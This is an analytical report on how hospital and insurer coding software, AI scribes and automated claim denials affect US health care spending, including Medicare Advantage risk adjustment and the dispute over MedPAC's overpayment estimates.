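One Blue Cross insurer audited maternity records at a hospital system that was among the most extreme cases in the country. The system coded the anaemia in 2.9% of maternity admissions in 2022 and 23.5% in 2024. The auditors, working with the insurer's own obstetrician, found that fewer than 20% of cases met established clinical criteria.

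In September 2026, the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association published a broader analysis estimating that greater coding intensity had cost its member companies an extra $942 million over 2024 and 2025, compared with 2023. Secondary diagnoses accounted for $653 million of this, according to Niasse (2026) in *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs*. Digital Trends' *There's another reason to scoff at AI* reports more than 55,000 additional complex cases, or about $11,800 each. According to Common Dreams, the share of all inpatient cases billed as complex rose from 37% at the beginning of 2023 to 40% at the end of 2025.

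The main example this time was major bowel surgery. Between early 2023 and late 2025, diagnoses of partial intestinal blockage among these patients rose by 55% and diagnoses of acidosis by 33%. At the hospitals where coding had grown fastest, more of the operations counted as complex, yet intensive care use, transfusions, repeat operations and time in hospital stayed similar or fell. Together, these four measures are stronger evidence than transfusions alone that the patients had not become sicker.

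### How well the figures hold up

The insurers have an interest in the result because they pay these bills and negotiate prices with the hospitals they are criticising. That is a reason to look closely at the choices they made, though not to dismiss the result.

Their estimate of the cost depends on a simple comparison. Wennberg and colleagues calculated what insurers would have paid if the mix of complex and simple stays had remained as it was in the baseline period, and they attributed the difference to coding. In its simplest form:

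extra spending = N × (s₁ − s₀) × (p_c − p_s)

Here N is the number of stays, s₀ and s₁ are the shares of complex stays before and after, and p_c and p_s are the prices of a complex and a simple stay. The September figures fit the same form, with 55,000 extra cases at $11,800 each coming to about $650 million. The formula removes general price rises, but it counts every increase in the complex share as coding, including any caused by sicker patients.

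Neither analysis establishes that AI was responsible. Insurance claims do not record whether software proposed a diagnosis, and Wennberg and colleagues did not know which hospitals in their study used such software. They relied on timing, supported by press releases and hospital surveys, one with only 43 respondents. Digital Health Insights likewise called the link to AI suggestive but not definitive.

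The timing is not especially good evidence either. Wennberg and colleagues describe 2022–2023 as a baseline before significant adoption of AI. But the share of complex stays at the fastest-growing hospitals had already reached 54.2% by the last quarter of 2023, so more than half of their total rise had happened by then. Ambient scribes probably didn't cause much of the increase, because in those years hospitals used them mostly in outpatient clinics. Of the four products that Dai and colleagues listed in 2025, only Ambience's was already typically used for inpatients, while Abridge was still expanding into inpatient care. Consultants, larger coding departments and software that scans records for diagnoses are more plausible causes.

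The choice of groups creates a further problem, because hospitals selected for a rise in their coding rate will show a rise whatever caused it. Coding rates vary by chance, particularly in small maternity units. A unit with 250 births in three years has about 21 a quarter, so a single extra diagnosis raises its quarterly rate by almost five percentage points. Picking the units with the largest increases tends to select those with an unusually low rate at the start and an unusually high one at the end. A threshold of 30% growth also favours hospitals that started low, because a rate of 4% has to rise by only 1.2 percentage points to reach it, while a rate of 8% has to rise by 2.4.

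Chance can't explain everything. The share of complex stays at the fastest-growing hospitals rose in almost every quarter, and random variation would have been more erratic. Coded anaemia also rose across all the maternity admissions in the study, from 6.8% to 9.3%, while transfusions rose only from 1.0% to 1.1%. This comparison is less dramatic but more reliable, because it doesn't select hospitals for their growth.

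The fast-growing hospitals may have been catching up with the others in coding anaemia. At the start, they coded it in 4.0% of births, about half the rate elsewhere, and had 20 transfusions for every 100 coded cases, compared with 14 elsewhere. We would expect this if they had been recording only the more serious cases. RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective* points out that not every hospital's documentation staff review maternity records, and that those who do often find this anaemia, especially after caesarean sections. A hospital that extended its reviews to maternity records would show a sudden jump in coded anaemia with or without AI.

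Catching up with other hospitals explains a rise from 4% to about 8% better than it explains a rise to 12.3%. But nobody has shown that the other hospitals' rate of 8.2% is the correct benchmark. If those hospitals also miss many cases, the true rate could be closer to 12.3% than to 8.2%.

The audit is the only part of this evidence that compares codes with patients' records. The hospital system coded anaemia in 23.5% of its maternity patients, but if the audited cases were typical, fewer than 4.7% had anaemia that met the criteria. Ordinary hospitals code it in about 8%, so either this system had unusually healthy patients, or many ordinary hospitals overcode too, or the auditors used stricter criteria than most hospitals do. Wennberg and colleagues do not report the criteria or the number of records, and an insurer chose the system because it was extreme. The audit shows that serious overcoding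 happens, but we can't use it to estimate how common it is.

The larger totals deserve less weight. *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher Health Care Costs*, a Blue Cross Blue Shield Association press release about the March study, attributes roughly $663 million in inpatient spending and at least $1.67 billion in outpatient spending nationwide to aggressive coding with AI, but the study describes an analysis of inpatient claims only. A smaller discrepancy is that Wennberg and colleagues put the cost of the anaemia diagnosis at $22 million over the whole period, while the association's summary gives the same figure for one year. Wennberg and colleagues' more modest estimate is easier to interpret. They attribute a fifth of the roughly 9% rise in inpatient costs per member from 2023 to 2024, or just under two percentage points, to coding.

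### The hospitals' reply

The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the insurers' claims unsubstantiated. It argues that the population is ageing, that chronic disease is becoming more common, and that simpler operations have moved to outpatient clinics, which leaves hospitals with the harder cases. It adds that coding guidelines have changed and that AI makes records more accurate. It also accuses insurers of inconsistency, since some describe their members as sicker when higher risk scores raise their income.

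The move to outpatient care could cause a formula like the one above to overstate excess spending. If a hospital has 100 stays, 40 of them complex, and ten simple operations move to a clinic, its complex share rises from 40% to 44% (40 of 90). The formula would count four extra complex cases and, at $11,800 each, about $47,000 of excess spending, even though patients are no sicker and coding has not changed.

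The shift of easy cases to outpatient clinics doesn't explain the childbirth figures, because very few births have moved there. It also fits poorly with the bowel operations. If the easy cases had gone elsewhere, the remaining patients should have needed longer stays and more intensive care on average, but at the fastest-growing hospitals they did not. Ageing is slow, and private insurance mostly covers people under 65, so ageing can hardly explain why one tenth of hospitals changed so much more than the rest in three years.

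Hospitals can't use their case-mix index to show that more severe coding reflects more severe illness. The index is the average weight of a hospital's DRGs, so when a hospital adds acidosis to a claim and the stay moves up a tier, the index rises whether or not the patient is any sicker. The association still treats the index as a measure of how sick patients are, and reports that it rose by about 5% from 2019 to 2024.

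The claim that records have improved is a much stronger part of the reply. Companies that sell coding software say that it corrects years of under-documentation, as LaPointe (2026) reported in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*. A provider expert made the same argument about the March study to HFMA (2026), an association of health care finance managers. The insurers' main test cannot rule this out. Luke Chalker, a co-author of the September analysis, reasons that sicker patients would have received more treatment, which is a good argument against the idea that patients became sicker. But better software would also produce more diagnoses and no more treatment if doctors had been seeing and treating a condition without recording it.

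A hospital claim paid by DRG may also omit some treatments, such as the iron tablets doctors often give for mild anaemia or the fluids they often give for mild acidosis.

Yet insurers can pay too much even if every new code is correct. The price of a complex stay reflects what such stays cost when hospitals coded fewer patients as complex. Suppose those patients cost $12,000 more to treat than simple ones, and the insurer set its price to match. Software then finds real but mild complications in patients who cost only $2,000 more. The insurer overpays by $10,000 for each of them, although the hospital has broken no rule. This is extremal failure, in which people rely on a proxy outside the range where they checked it. The overpayment will continue until the insurer recalculates its prices. Hospitals that did not adopt the software will then receive less for the same patients.

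The dispute over whether hospitals are "upcoding" therefore mixes two questions, whether the records are accurate and whether the prices are accurate. The insurers have fairly good evidence that payments rose without a matching rise in care, but little evidence that the diagnoses were wrong, except at the audited hospital system.

### What scribes do to doctors' billing

Research on scribes can at least identify who used the software. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) studied doctors at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, April 2026) combined data from five academic health systems, including UCSF. Aslim and colleagues studied the introduction of Abridge in a network of six hospitals. All three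 studies compared how clinicians' work changed after they got a scribe with the change over the same period among colleagues without one.

| Study | Clinicians with access to a scribe | Extra visits per clinician | Extra billing per clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holmgren and colleagues | 698 | 0.80 a week | 1.81 units a week, or $3,044 a year |
| Rotenstein and colleagues | 1,809 | 0.49 a week | $167 a month |
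| Aslim and colleagues | 1,868 | 5 to 6 a month | about 35 units a month |

At UCSF, doctors with a scribe saw more patients and billed slightly more per visit, by 0.04 units. Insurers did not deny a larger share of claims. This is only mildly reassuring, because an insurer that sees just the claim is unlikely to notice an exaggerated note. Insurers may also downcode a visit, paying for it at a lower level without denying it, which a count of denials could miss. Holmgren and colleagues leave open whether the extra units reflect more care, more accurate coding or upcoding, and they call for randomised studies.

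The five-site study found an even smaller effect on revenue, $167 a month. Spread over about two extra visits, that is $79 a visit, close to what Medicare pays for a fairly simple appointment. The extra visits could therefore account for all of the money without any change in coding, although Rotenstein and colleagues also mention a shift towards higher-level codes as a possible cause. Before adjustment, weekly visits fell by 1.47 among clinicians with a scribe and by 1.83 among the others, so the extra visits appear to reflect a smaller decline rather than an increase.

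Clinicians at four of the five sites chose whether to have a scribe, and so did the doctors at UCSF. People who volunteer for new software may differ from their colleagues in ways that also affect billing. Holmgren and colleagues found no sign that the two groups were already diverging before the scribes were introduced, which reduces this concern, but doctors may still have signed up just as they were planning to see more patients.

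Aslim and colleagues have a better design in this respect, because the network gave doctors access at different times and did not tell them the date in advance. They report a much larger effect, an increase of about 20% in units of work, part of which came from three more visits a month at the two highest levels. They conclude that the care really was more complex, because a scribe captures the content of a visit more fully. That is a reason to expect some accurate coding, but they did not compare the notes with what happened during the visits, and a scribe that exaggerated would have produced the same billing data.

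Their numbers are also hard to reconcile. They report the increase as about 35 units a month and as 21% of an earlier average of 226.8, but 35 is only 15% of 226.8. The extra visits don't account for 35 units either. Six more visits at 2.80 units each would add 16.8, and moving three others from 1.30 units to 2.80 would add 4.5, about 21 in total. The rest would have to come from new patients, procedures or other services. Until a later version explains the difference, the result from five sites is a safer guide to the usual size of the effect.

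Vendors advertise much larger gains. Wennberg and colleagues quote one scribe company's claim of an extra $13,000 per clinician a year, which is four to six times what the UCSF and five-site studies found. Both studies used Medicare's prices, and private insurers often pay more, so the real gap is probably smaller. One coding-software company promises a return of five dollars for every dollar spent. Dai and colleagues collected similar reports from vendors and their customers. Abridge, for example, says that doctors at Riverside Health in Virginia billed 11% more units of work. At Texas Oncology, a cancer practice, the average number of diagnoses recorded per visit rose from 3.0 to 4.1 with a scribe. Companies have an incentive to publicise their most successful customers, so these figures are better evidence of what vendors think hospitals want than of what a typical hospital will get.

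None of the three studies suggests that scribes have greatly changed the billing of office visits by exaggerating. The insurers' most striking results come from inpatient care, where one added diagnosis can be worth thousands of dollars and software other than scribes does most of the searching for diagnoses.

### How to tell better records from exploitation

A hospital group could introduce coding software ward by ward in random order. This would avoid the bias that arises when wards volunteer, and would show how many diagnoses the software adds. It would not show whether those diagnoses are right, so doctors would also need to review a random sample of records without knowing which wards had the software or what the hospital had billed. They would need to look for both missed and unsupported diagnoses. Insurers' auditors usually concentrate on codes that raised a payment, so they have almost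 no chance of discovering that a hospital has billed too little.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 new mothers have anaemia that meets the agreed criteria. Without software, the hospital codes 50 mothers as anaemic, of whom 45 really are. With software, it codes 120, of whom 90 really are. The claims show only that the number of diagnoses more than doubled. The reviewers would see that missed cases fell from 55 to 10 and false ones rose from 5 to 30. The hospital's records would have improved, but the insurer would also be paying for more patients who were not anaemic.

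A second comparison, similar to Dafny's study, could use the DRG tiers. If a mother already has a major complication, adding anaemia to her record earns the hospital nothing extra. Software that only completes records should find missed anaemia in her record as readily as in anyone else's. If it adds the diagnosis mainly where it would move the stay up a tier, then payment is guiding the search. The added diagnoses could still be true, since an honest hospital might also ask its busy doctors only about diagnoses that raise its payment, but the coded data would misrepresent who is ill.

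The most direct test would randomly assign half the wards a version of the software that ranks its suggestions by their effect on payment, and the other half a version that ranks them by clinical importance and has no information about prices. Both versions would save doctors the same amount of typing. If the first version produced more diagnoses that reviewers rejected, the difference would measure how many came from optimising for revenue rather than from ordinary software mistakes.

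For office visits, reviewers could compare the scribe's recording with the signed note. Dai and colleagues recommend random audits of this kind to detect "chart-stuffing". At the network that Aslim and colleagues studied, Abridge keeps recordings for only 30 days, so the hospital would have to set aside a sample before anyone queried the bill. A recording can show that the doctor discussed a patient's blood pressure, but not whether the doctor would have raised the subject without the software's suggestion. To judge that, reviewers would need the software's log of what it suggested, when, and which suggestions the doctor refused.

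## Risk scores in Medicare Advantage

An extra diagnosis can raise a hospital's payment for one stay. In Medicare Advantage, a diagnosis that a doctor records once can raise an insurer's income for all of the following year, even if the patient is never treated for it. About 35 million people, more than half of those eligible, belong to these plans, and the government will pay their insurers about $615 billion in 2026.

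### How a diagnosis becomes a payment

Medicare pays insurers a base rate multiplied by each member's risk score so that they do not profit from avoiding sick people. If it instead paid a flat $12,000 a year per member, an insurer would make $8,000 on a member who costs $4,000 and lose $8,000 on one who costs $20,000.

CMS first sorts diagnosis codes into condition categories, which are groups of related conditions that cost about the same to treat. Many codes belong to no category and don't affect payment. When categories describe degrees of the same disease, only the most severe counts, so a patient coded with both stage 3 and stage 4 kidney disease is scored only for stage 4. CMS uses the records of traditional Medicare, the government's fee-for-service programme, to estimate how much each category adds to a person's expected cost. It then adds these amounts to an amount for the person's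 age and sex. A score of 1 means that the person's expected cost equals the average for traditional Medicare members.

The diagnoses must come from a hospital or a face-to-face visit (video counts), and the medical record must support them. They must also be recorded again each year. Diagnoses from 2025 determine payments for 2026, so if nobody records a member's lifelong diabetes in 2025, the insurer gets nothing for it in 2026. This gives even a scrupulous insurer a reason to look for diagnoses every year.

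A hypothetical 76-year-old woman with diabetes and heart failure belongs to a plan whose insurer has a base rate of $12,000. During the year, someone adds a diagnosis of severe obesity to her record.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Age and sex | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Diabetes | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Heart failure | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Severe obesity | – | 0.2 |
| Risk score | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Payment for the year | $10,800 | $13,200 |

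The diagnosis is worth $2,400, or about $2,260 after CMS cuts every Medicare Advantage score by 5.9% to offset heavier coding. *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, calculates nearly $2,000 for a similar case using the real 2026 values.

In Medicare Advantage, each new condition category adds to the risk score, whereas a hospital usually gains nothing from recording a second complication of the same rank. Software can therefore raise the score further by continuing to search a record after it has found one category.

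As with hospital stays, Medicare can overpay even when every added diagnosis is true. Traditional Medicare mostly pays doctors by the procedure, so they have little reason to record every diagnosis. If they record severe obesity in only half the people who have it, the cost of treating the other half raises the estimates for age, diabetes and the other factors. An insurer that records every case then collects the full amount for obesity as well as the inflated amounts for those other factors.

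### Where the extra diagnoses come from

Insurers look for possible diagnoses in data they already hold. A prescription for insulin suggests diabetes, and old claims list conditions that nobody has recorded yet this year. Some insurers then send doctors a form listing the suspected diagnoses, according to *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), a chapter in the yearly report of the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress. The doctor confirms them and puts them on later claims, and the insurer pays for each completed form or each diagnosis.

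An insurer can also buy a medical practice or pay it a share of the insurer's revenue. MedPAC cites a study of primary care doctors who joined corporate practices, many of which have revenue-sharing contracts. Their Medicare Advantage patients' risk scores rose by 25% within two years and 35% within five. The patients' use of care did not rise to match, and neither did a second risk score based on their prescriptions.

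Health risk assessments are a second source. A clinician goes through a questionnaire with the member, either at a yearly check-up or during a home visit that the insurer arranges. In 2022 these assessments identified 17.1 million condition categories, and for 5.7 million of them MedPAC found no treatment at any other visit or hospital stay that year. Some of those conditions may have needed no treatment. In the other cases, either the patient went without care or the diagnosis was wrong. The 5.7 million brought insurers about $15 billion in 2023, about a fifth of it from home visits.

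Chart reviews brought in more, about $24 billion. In a chart review, the insurer searches members' medical records for diagnoses missing from the claims. Insurers can have a good reason to do this, since a doctor may forget a code or run out of spaces on the form. But several lawsuits allege that insurers looked only for codes to add and ignored unsupported codes they had already submitted.

Suppose a review finds vascular disease in an old note. The insurer can link the diagnosis to a visit it has already reported or submit it unlinked. A link lets CMS see that the patient saw someone that day and what the visit was for. Without one, CMS has to trust the insurer unless someone audits the record. A link is still weak evidence, because it doesn't show that the doctor treated the disease at that visit. An unlinked diagnosis isn't necessarily suspect, since the insurer may have failed to report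 the visit.

According to KFF, unlinked reviews supplied a third of the diagnoses that chart reviews added in 2022. Fiedler (2026) cites an estimate that they raised average risk scores by 1.8% in 2021. In 2027, CMS will stop counting most diagnoses from unlinked reviews, but it will still count those from linked reviews, which supplied the other two-thirds in 2022.

Software makes chart reviews more profitable by choosing which charts to read. Suppose a nurse costs $30 per chart read, one chart in a hundred contains a new diagnosis, and each new diagnosis is worth $3,400 (MedPAC's average for the 20 most common categories). Reading charts at random earns an average of $34 for every $30 spent. If software picks out a group in which one chart in ten contains a new diagnosis, the same $30 earns $340. Using a language model to read the charts would also reduce the $30 cost.

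Some insurers and their suppliers appear to have used AI in this way for years. MedPAC's sources for the practice date from 2020. One of them is Blue Health Intelligence, the company whose analysts later criticised hospitals for coding too intensively.

### How much more Medicare pays

In March 2026, MedPAC estimated that Medicare spends 14% more on Medicare Advantage members than it would on the same people in traditional Medicare, a difference of $76 billion for the year.

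| | Percentage of cost in traditional Medicare | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Before the two effects below | 99% | −$3 billion |
| Favourable selection | +11 points | +$57 billion |
| Coding intensity, after the offset | +4 points | +$22 billion |
| Total | 114% | +$76 billion |

(KFF attributes $28 billion to coding in 2026, but that is MedPAC's figure for 2025.)

Most of the excess therefore comes from favourable selection, in which people who join Medicare Advantage tend to cost less than their risk scores predict, even before their new insurer records any extra diagnoses. Two women may both score 1.1, though one sees a doctor about every ache and the other avoids doctors. If the second is more willing to accept a plan with a restricted list of doctors, Medicare will pay her insurer too much. Insurers can encourage this selection by designing benefits that put off people likely to cost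 more than their scores predict, but it also happens without such design.

Medical spending is uneven, which makes the problem worse. The USC Schaeffer Center's *MedPAC Findings Versus the Insurance Industry* (2026) reports that average risk-adjusted spending is about three and a half times the median. A few very expensive patients raise the average on which CMS bases its payments, so an insurer with slightly fewer of them gains a lot.

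To measure selection, MedPAC takes people who switched from traditional Medicare to Medicare Advantage and compares their costs in the year before the switch with the costs predicted from their risk scores. It then models how the gap changes as some leave and others become more typical. It applies the results to members who were never in traditional Medicare, after matching them on characteristics such as the year they joined and whether they qualify for Medicaid. For 2023, it found that members would have cost 91% of the predicted amount in traditional Medicare. Medicare was therefore paying for $10,000 of expected care for every $9,100 that members would have cost, an excess of about 10%.

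Coding intensity needs a different method, because the extra diagnoses appear only after people join. MedPAC's *Medicare Advantage* (2026), a set of tables published in July, gives the calculation in words. As a formula it is:

coding intensity = (R_MA / R_TM) / (D_MA / D_TM) − 1

R is the average risk score in Medicare Advantage (MA) or traditional Medicare (TM). D is the average score predicted from demographics alone (age, sex, Medicaid eligibility and whether the person lives in an institution). If MA scores were 21% higher than TM scores, but would be 10% higher based on demographics alone, coding intensity would be 1.21/1.10 − 1, or 10%.

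That is close to MedPAC's actual projection for 2026, which is 10.3% before the offset. The offset removes 5.9% of the inflated score, which leaves payments about 4% too high (1.103 × 0.941 ≈ 1.04). CMS would have to remove 9.3% to cancel the inflation completely.

The 4% is a projection from 2024 data, the latest available, and it depends on how fast coding grows. MedPAC assumed growth of 0.7 percentage points a year, based on the change from 2023 to 2024. A year earlier it had assumed 1.6 points. If growth returned to 1.6 points in 2025 and 2026, the excess would be about 5.5%, which would cost roughly $9 billion more.

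### An uneven advantage

Coding intensity varies widely between insurers. Among the ten largest in 2024, it ranged from about 8% below traditional Medicare to about 20% above it. Eight insurers of various sizes exceeded 20%. CMS reduces every insurer's risk scores by the same 5.9%, which penalises the roughly half of insurers that code least, covering 16% of members, and leaves the heaviest coders with most of their gain.

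Higher risk scores affect competition because insurers use part of the money they bring in for extra benefits, such as dental care, that attract members. MedPAC illustrates this with three hypothetical plans that cover identical people at an identical cost of $900 a month. A plan with a mediocre quality rating and a risk score of 0.97 can offer $15 a month in extra benefits. A plan with the same risk score and the top quality rating can offer $49. A third plan has the same mediocre rating as the first but codes its members up to a score of 1.03, and it can offer $52, which is more than the top-rated plan.

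An insurer that codes modestly may therefore lose members to one that codes heavily, even if nobody at either company set out to exploit anything. Chris Klomp, the director of Medicare, said in January 2026 that risk adjustment should not be "a source of competitive advantage" (Managed Healthcare Executive, *Stop the gaming*, 2026).

### The dispute over the estimates

Insurers and their allies reject MedPAC's figures. On the day the March report appeared, the insurer-backed Better Medicare Alliance released a memo, *Before You Read MedPAC's March Report* (Buck, 2026). It contrasted MedPAC's earlier estimate of 10% for coding with a new analysis by CMS officials that put it at 1.5–2%.

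These figures are based on different payment rules. The CMS officials calculated what the excess would have been in 2022 if V28, the current version of the risk model, had been in force. V28 drops or reduces payment for many conditions that Medicare Advantage insurers code unusually often, and CMS phased it in between 2024 and 2026. Under the rules that applied in 2022, CMS and MedPAC both estimate an excess of 10%.

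KFF and the USC Schaeffer Center both attribute the remaining gap between 1.5–2% for 2022 and MedPAC's 4% for 2026 to growth in coding over the four years. The arithmetic supports this explanation, because closing the gap requires growth of only 0.5 to 0.6 points a year, slightly less than MedPAC assumes.

The CMS officials used MedPAC's method, so the agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent. Both estimates assume that Medicare Advantage members are as sick, on average, as people in traditional Medicare with the same demographics. MedPAC (2026) lists this assumption as a limitation in a research summary from June. If members were 2% sicker, the excess from coding would fall from about 4% to about 2%.

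MedPAC describes a study that used laboratory results and medical records, not payment data, to measure how common several conditions were. After adjusting for age and sex, it found that obesity and chronic kidney disease were no more common in Medicare Advantage than in traditional Medicare. Yet another study found that, in the data that determine payment, insurers reported obesity 96% more often and stage 3 kidney disease 56% more often. This supports MedPAC's assumption for those conditions, although it doesn't show which programme's records are more accurate. The first study did find that diabetes was more common in Medicare Advantage.

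*CMS effectively rebuts MedPAC estimates on coding intensity in Medicare* (2025), from the insurers' trade association AHIP, makes the weaker argument that CMS rejected MedPAC's estimates when it kept the offset at 5.9%, the legal minimum. But CMS has chosen the minimum every year since 2014, while MedPAC's estimate of the remaining excess has varied between 2% and 10%, so the choice is weak evidence of what CMS believes.

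The insurers have a stronger case when they complain that the estimates are unstable. Buck cites a report that a change of method nearly quadrupled MedPAC's figure for 2024. New data can also change the estimates a lot. Between its 2025 and 2026 reports, MedPAC cut its estimate of coding intensity for 2025, before the offset, from 16.4% to 12.5%.

Favourable selection matters more than coding, since $54 billion of the excess would remain if coding added nothing. Insurers' associations sponsored a report that criticises MedPAC for inferring what members would cost from traditional Medicare's data instead of using records of their care in Medicare Advantage. The USC Schaeffer Center replies that those records are too incomplete. It also criticises a study by the data company Inovalon, which found that Medicare Advantage attracts people who cost more than expected. That study left out most members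 because it followed only 10,287 people who had continuous insurance before they turned 65 and joined a plan within three months of their birthday. Another Inovalon study found even more favourable selection among new members than MedPAC does.

The reply is well informed but not neutral. One of its authors, Paul Ginsburg, is a former vice chair of MedPAC, and both authors helped write an earlier study of selection that the insurers' report criticises.

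The bids in which insurers tell CMS each year what they expect to spend on standard Medicare benefits offer a better check on MedPAC's adjustments for selection and extra coding. If there were no selection or extra coding, the bids for 2026 would imply that insurers provide medical care for 28% less than traditional Medicare. Recent studies put the saving at 12% to 16%. With MedPAC's adjustments, the bids imply 18%, which is still a little high but much easier to believe.

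The Congressional Budget Office has a lower estimate, projecting that the government will pay 5% to 10% more for Medicare Advantage, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *CBO Analysis Suggests $1 Trillion in Medicare Advantage Overpayments* (2026). The evidence that Medicare pays more is therefore strong, but the 14% figure is much less certain.

Some of the disagreement is about what to count. Insurers point to the extra benefits their members receive, worth $2,660 per member in 2026 by MedPAC's figures. MedPAC accepts that the higher payments help to fund these benefits, but its estimate covers only Medicare's spending. Everyone who pays the premium for Medicare's cover of doctors' services contributes about $175 a year towards the excess, including people in traditional Medicare, who get none of the extra benefits. The argument continued in September, when MedPAC's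 chair, Amol Navathe, defended the analysis at an insurers' lobbying event (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *MedPAC chair defends Medicare Advantage overpayment analysis at insurer lobby event*).

### How much of this is due to AI

Most of the problem predates modern AI. Since the risk model was introduced in 2004, lawyers have accused insurers of making members look sicker than they are, according to Mondaq's *Medicare Advantage Under Continued Scrutiny*. In 2017 the health policy researcher Richard Kronick predicted in *Projected Coding Intensity In Medicare Advantage Could Increase Medicare Spending* that coding would cost Medicare about $200 billion over the next decade. MedPAC's estimates for 2017 to 2026 total about $209 billion. The close match is partly luck, since Kronick could not have foreseen V28, but it suggests that language models aren't needed to explain the total.

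The timing supports the same conclusion. Coding intensity before the offset peaked at about 17% in 2022 and 2023. Payments in those years depended on diagnoses from 2021 and 2022, before hospitals and doctors made much use of language models. The latest scores, for 2024, reflect diagnoses from 2023, and growth under the old risk model had slowed by then. The data end too early to show the later effects of ambient scribes and newer chart-reading software. They also can't show how much the older software contributed, because MedPAC's estimates do not separate chart reviews that used AI from those that did not.

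Later data could still fail to show an effect from scribes, because MedPAC measures the gap between Medicare Advantage and traditional Medicare, and many doctors see patients from both. If scribes add diagnoses equally in each programme, the gap will stay the same even though both sets of records have changed. The gap could even narrow if scribes add more diagnoses in traditional Medicare.

To detect an effect of AI, researchers would need to know which insurers and practices adopted which software, and when. If risk scores rose faster at early adopters than at late ones, with no matching rise in illness in laboratory results and prescriptions, then the software probably increased coding intensity.

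V28 also lets researchers test whether payment influences which diagnoses an insurer's software looks for, much like the comparison of DRG tiers for hospitals. It removed angina (chest pain from poor blood flow to the heart) from the payment model, though patients still have it. If the software reports angina less often after the change, while its reports of conditions that still raise payments hold steady or rise, someone has probably tuned it to increase revenue. Researchers could also count the unsupported diagnoses that the software finds and the insurer deletes.

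## Automated denials and the contest between hospitals and insurers

Extra codes cost an insurer money when it pays doctors and hospitals by the visit or the stay, so insurers use software of their own to pay less. The aim is for members to get the care they need without anyone paying for care they don't. Because an insurer can't easily tell whether a treatment was necessary, the money it saves on claims serves as a proxy for the unnecessary care it avoids. But refusing a $1,000 scan saves $1,000 even if the scan would have found a tumour.

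The proxy has some value. *Administrative AI* (2026), from the Peterson Health Technology Institute, cites estimates that prior authorisation, the requirement to get an insurer's approval before treatment, cuts medical and drug spending by as much as 5%. (The institute gathered insurers, health systems, technology companies and federal agencies for a workshop in January 2026.) Some of that spending was surely waste, but the total saved can't show how much.

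### How software refuses or reduces a payment

Suppose a doctor wants 18 sessions of physiotherapy for a patient with back pain. The doctor's office finds out whether the insurer requires approval, fills in a form and attaches the patient's notes. Software can now do much of this, including drafting the argument that the treatment is necessary. The insurer's software then matches the patient to a policy, checks that the form is complete and compares the notes with the insurer's criteria. It can approve a clear case at once. Otherwise it passes the request to a nurse or doctor, who approves it, refuses it or asks for more information. After a refusal, the patient's doctor can send a fuller request, ask to speak to one of the insurer's doctors, or appeal.

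A request for justified care can fail at any of these points. A misspelt name or an out-of-date enrolment file may stop it before anyone considers the patient's back. The notes may describe the right symptoms in words the software does not match to the criteria. The criteria may suit most patients but not this one. A reviewer with a long queue may accept the software's recommendation without checking it, a habit known as automation bias. If the answer takes long enough, the patient may give up, which saves the insurer as much as a refusal would.

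After treatment, the insurer's software reviews the claim by comparing the bill with its payment rules and sometimes with the medical record. A wrong refusal at this stage does not stop the care, but it leaves the hospital or the patient to pay for it. Downcoding is a milder form of refusal in which the insurer still pays most of the bill.

### Cigna's cuts to high-level visits

In 2025 the insurer Cigna announced that from 1 October it would downcode some office visits billed at the two highest levels. The cut would be one level, according to ISMA's *Cigna launches new reimbursement policy*. Cantrell (2025), in *Cigna’s downcoding policy gets pushback from physician groups*, reports that the policy would target doctors who, in Cigna's view, consistently billed these levels when the main diagnosis and other claim details did not justify them. Cigna would apparently downcode the visits without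 reading the medical record. A doctor who disagreed could fax the record to Cigna and ask it to reconsider, and Cigna would remove "compliant" doctors from the programme, according to ACAAI's *Changes are coming to Cigna’s code review policies*.

A claim is a poor basis for this judgement. Two patients may both come in about insomnia, one to renew a prescription and the other with several illnesses and drugs that interact. The main diagnosis is the same, but the second visit is much harder. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine objected on behalf of patients like these, and the American Medical Association asked Cigna to rescind the policy because it conflicted with the coding guidelines.

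Small sums also discourage appeals. If, hypothetically, a cut costs a practice $45, an appeal takes $25 of staff time and half of appeals succeed, the practice recovers $22.50 on average and loses money by appealing. The insurer then keeps the money even for visits that deserved the higher level, and the small number of appeals makes its cuts look accurate. Doctors might also start to bill below the correct level to leave the programme.

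Accounts conflict on whether Cigna began the automatic cuts in October 2025. Dai and colleagues write that it did. AASM's *Cigna temporarily pauses downcoding policy* reports that Cigna agreed to a pause from 1 October, while an editor's note on Cantrell's article mentions a pause only in California. PHTI reports that other insurers have also paused, delayed or withdrawn such policies under pressure from doctors and state regulators. Legislators in Missouri and Indiana introduced bills in 2026 to restrict downcoding by AI.

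### Algorithms that predict length of care

The best-known lawsuit over automated denial concerns nH Predict, a program from naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020. The program compares a patient who has left hospital for a nursing facility with records of about six million others and predicts how many days of care the patient will need. Gene Lokken, aged 91, had broken his leg and ankle. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

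A prediction can be right on average but wrong for many patients. If people with similar injuries need between 10 and 30 days, and 20 on average, then ending everyone's cover at day 20 cuts off roughly half of them too soon. The risk depends on how much freedom staff have to depart from the prediction. Internal naviHealth documents set a target for 2023 of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted days, and staff who missed it risked discipline, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. Even if the target applied only to the average stay, staff would have had to offset an extra week for one patient by shortening other patients' stays.

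UnitedHealthcare denies that the program makes coverage decisions. It told The Minnesota Star Tribune that medical directors make those decisions, and that clinical staff use the tool to suggest and plan care (*Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, 2025).

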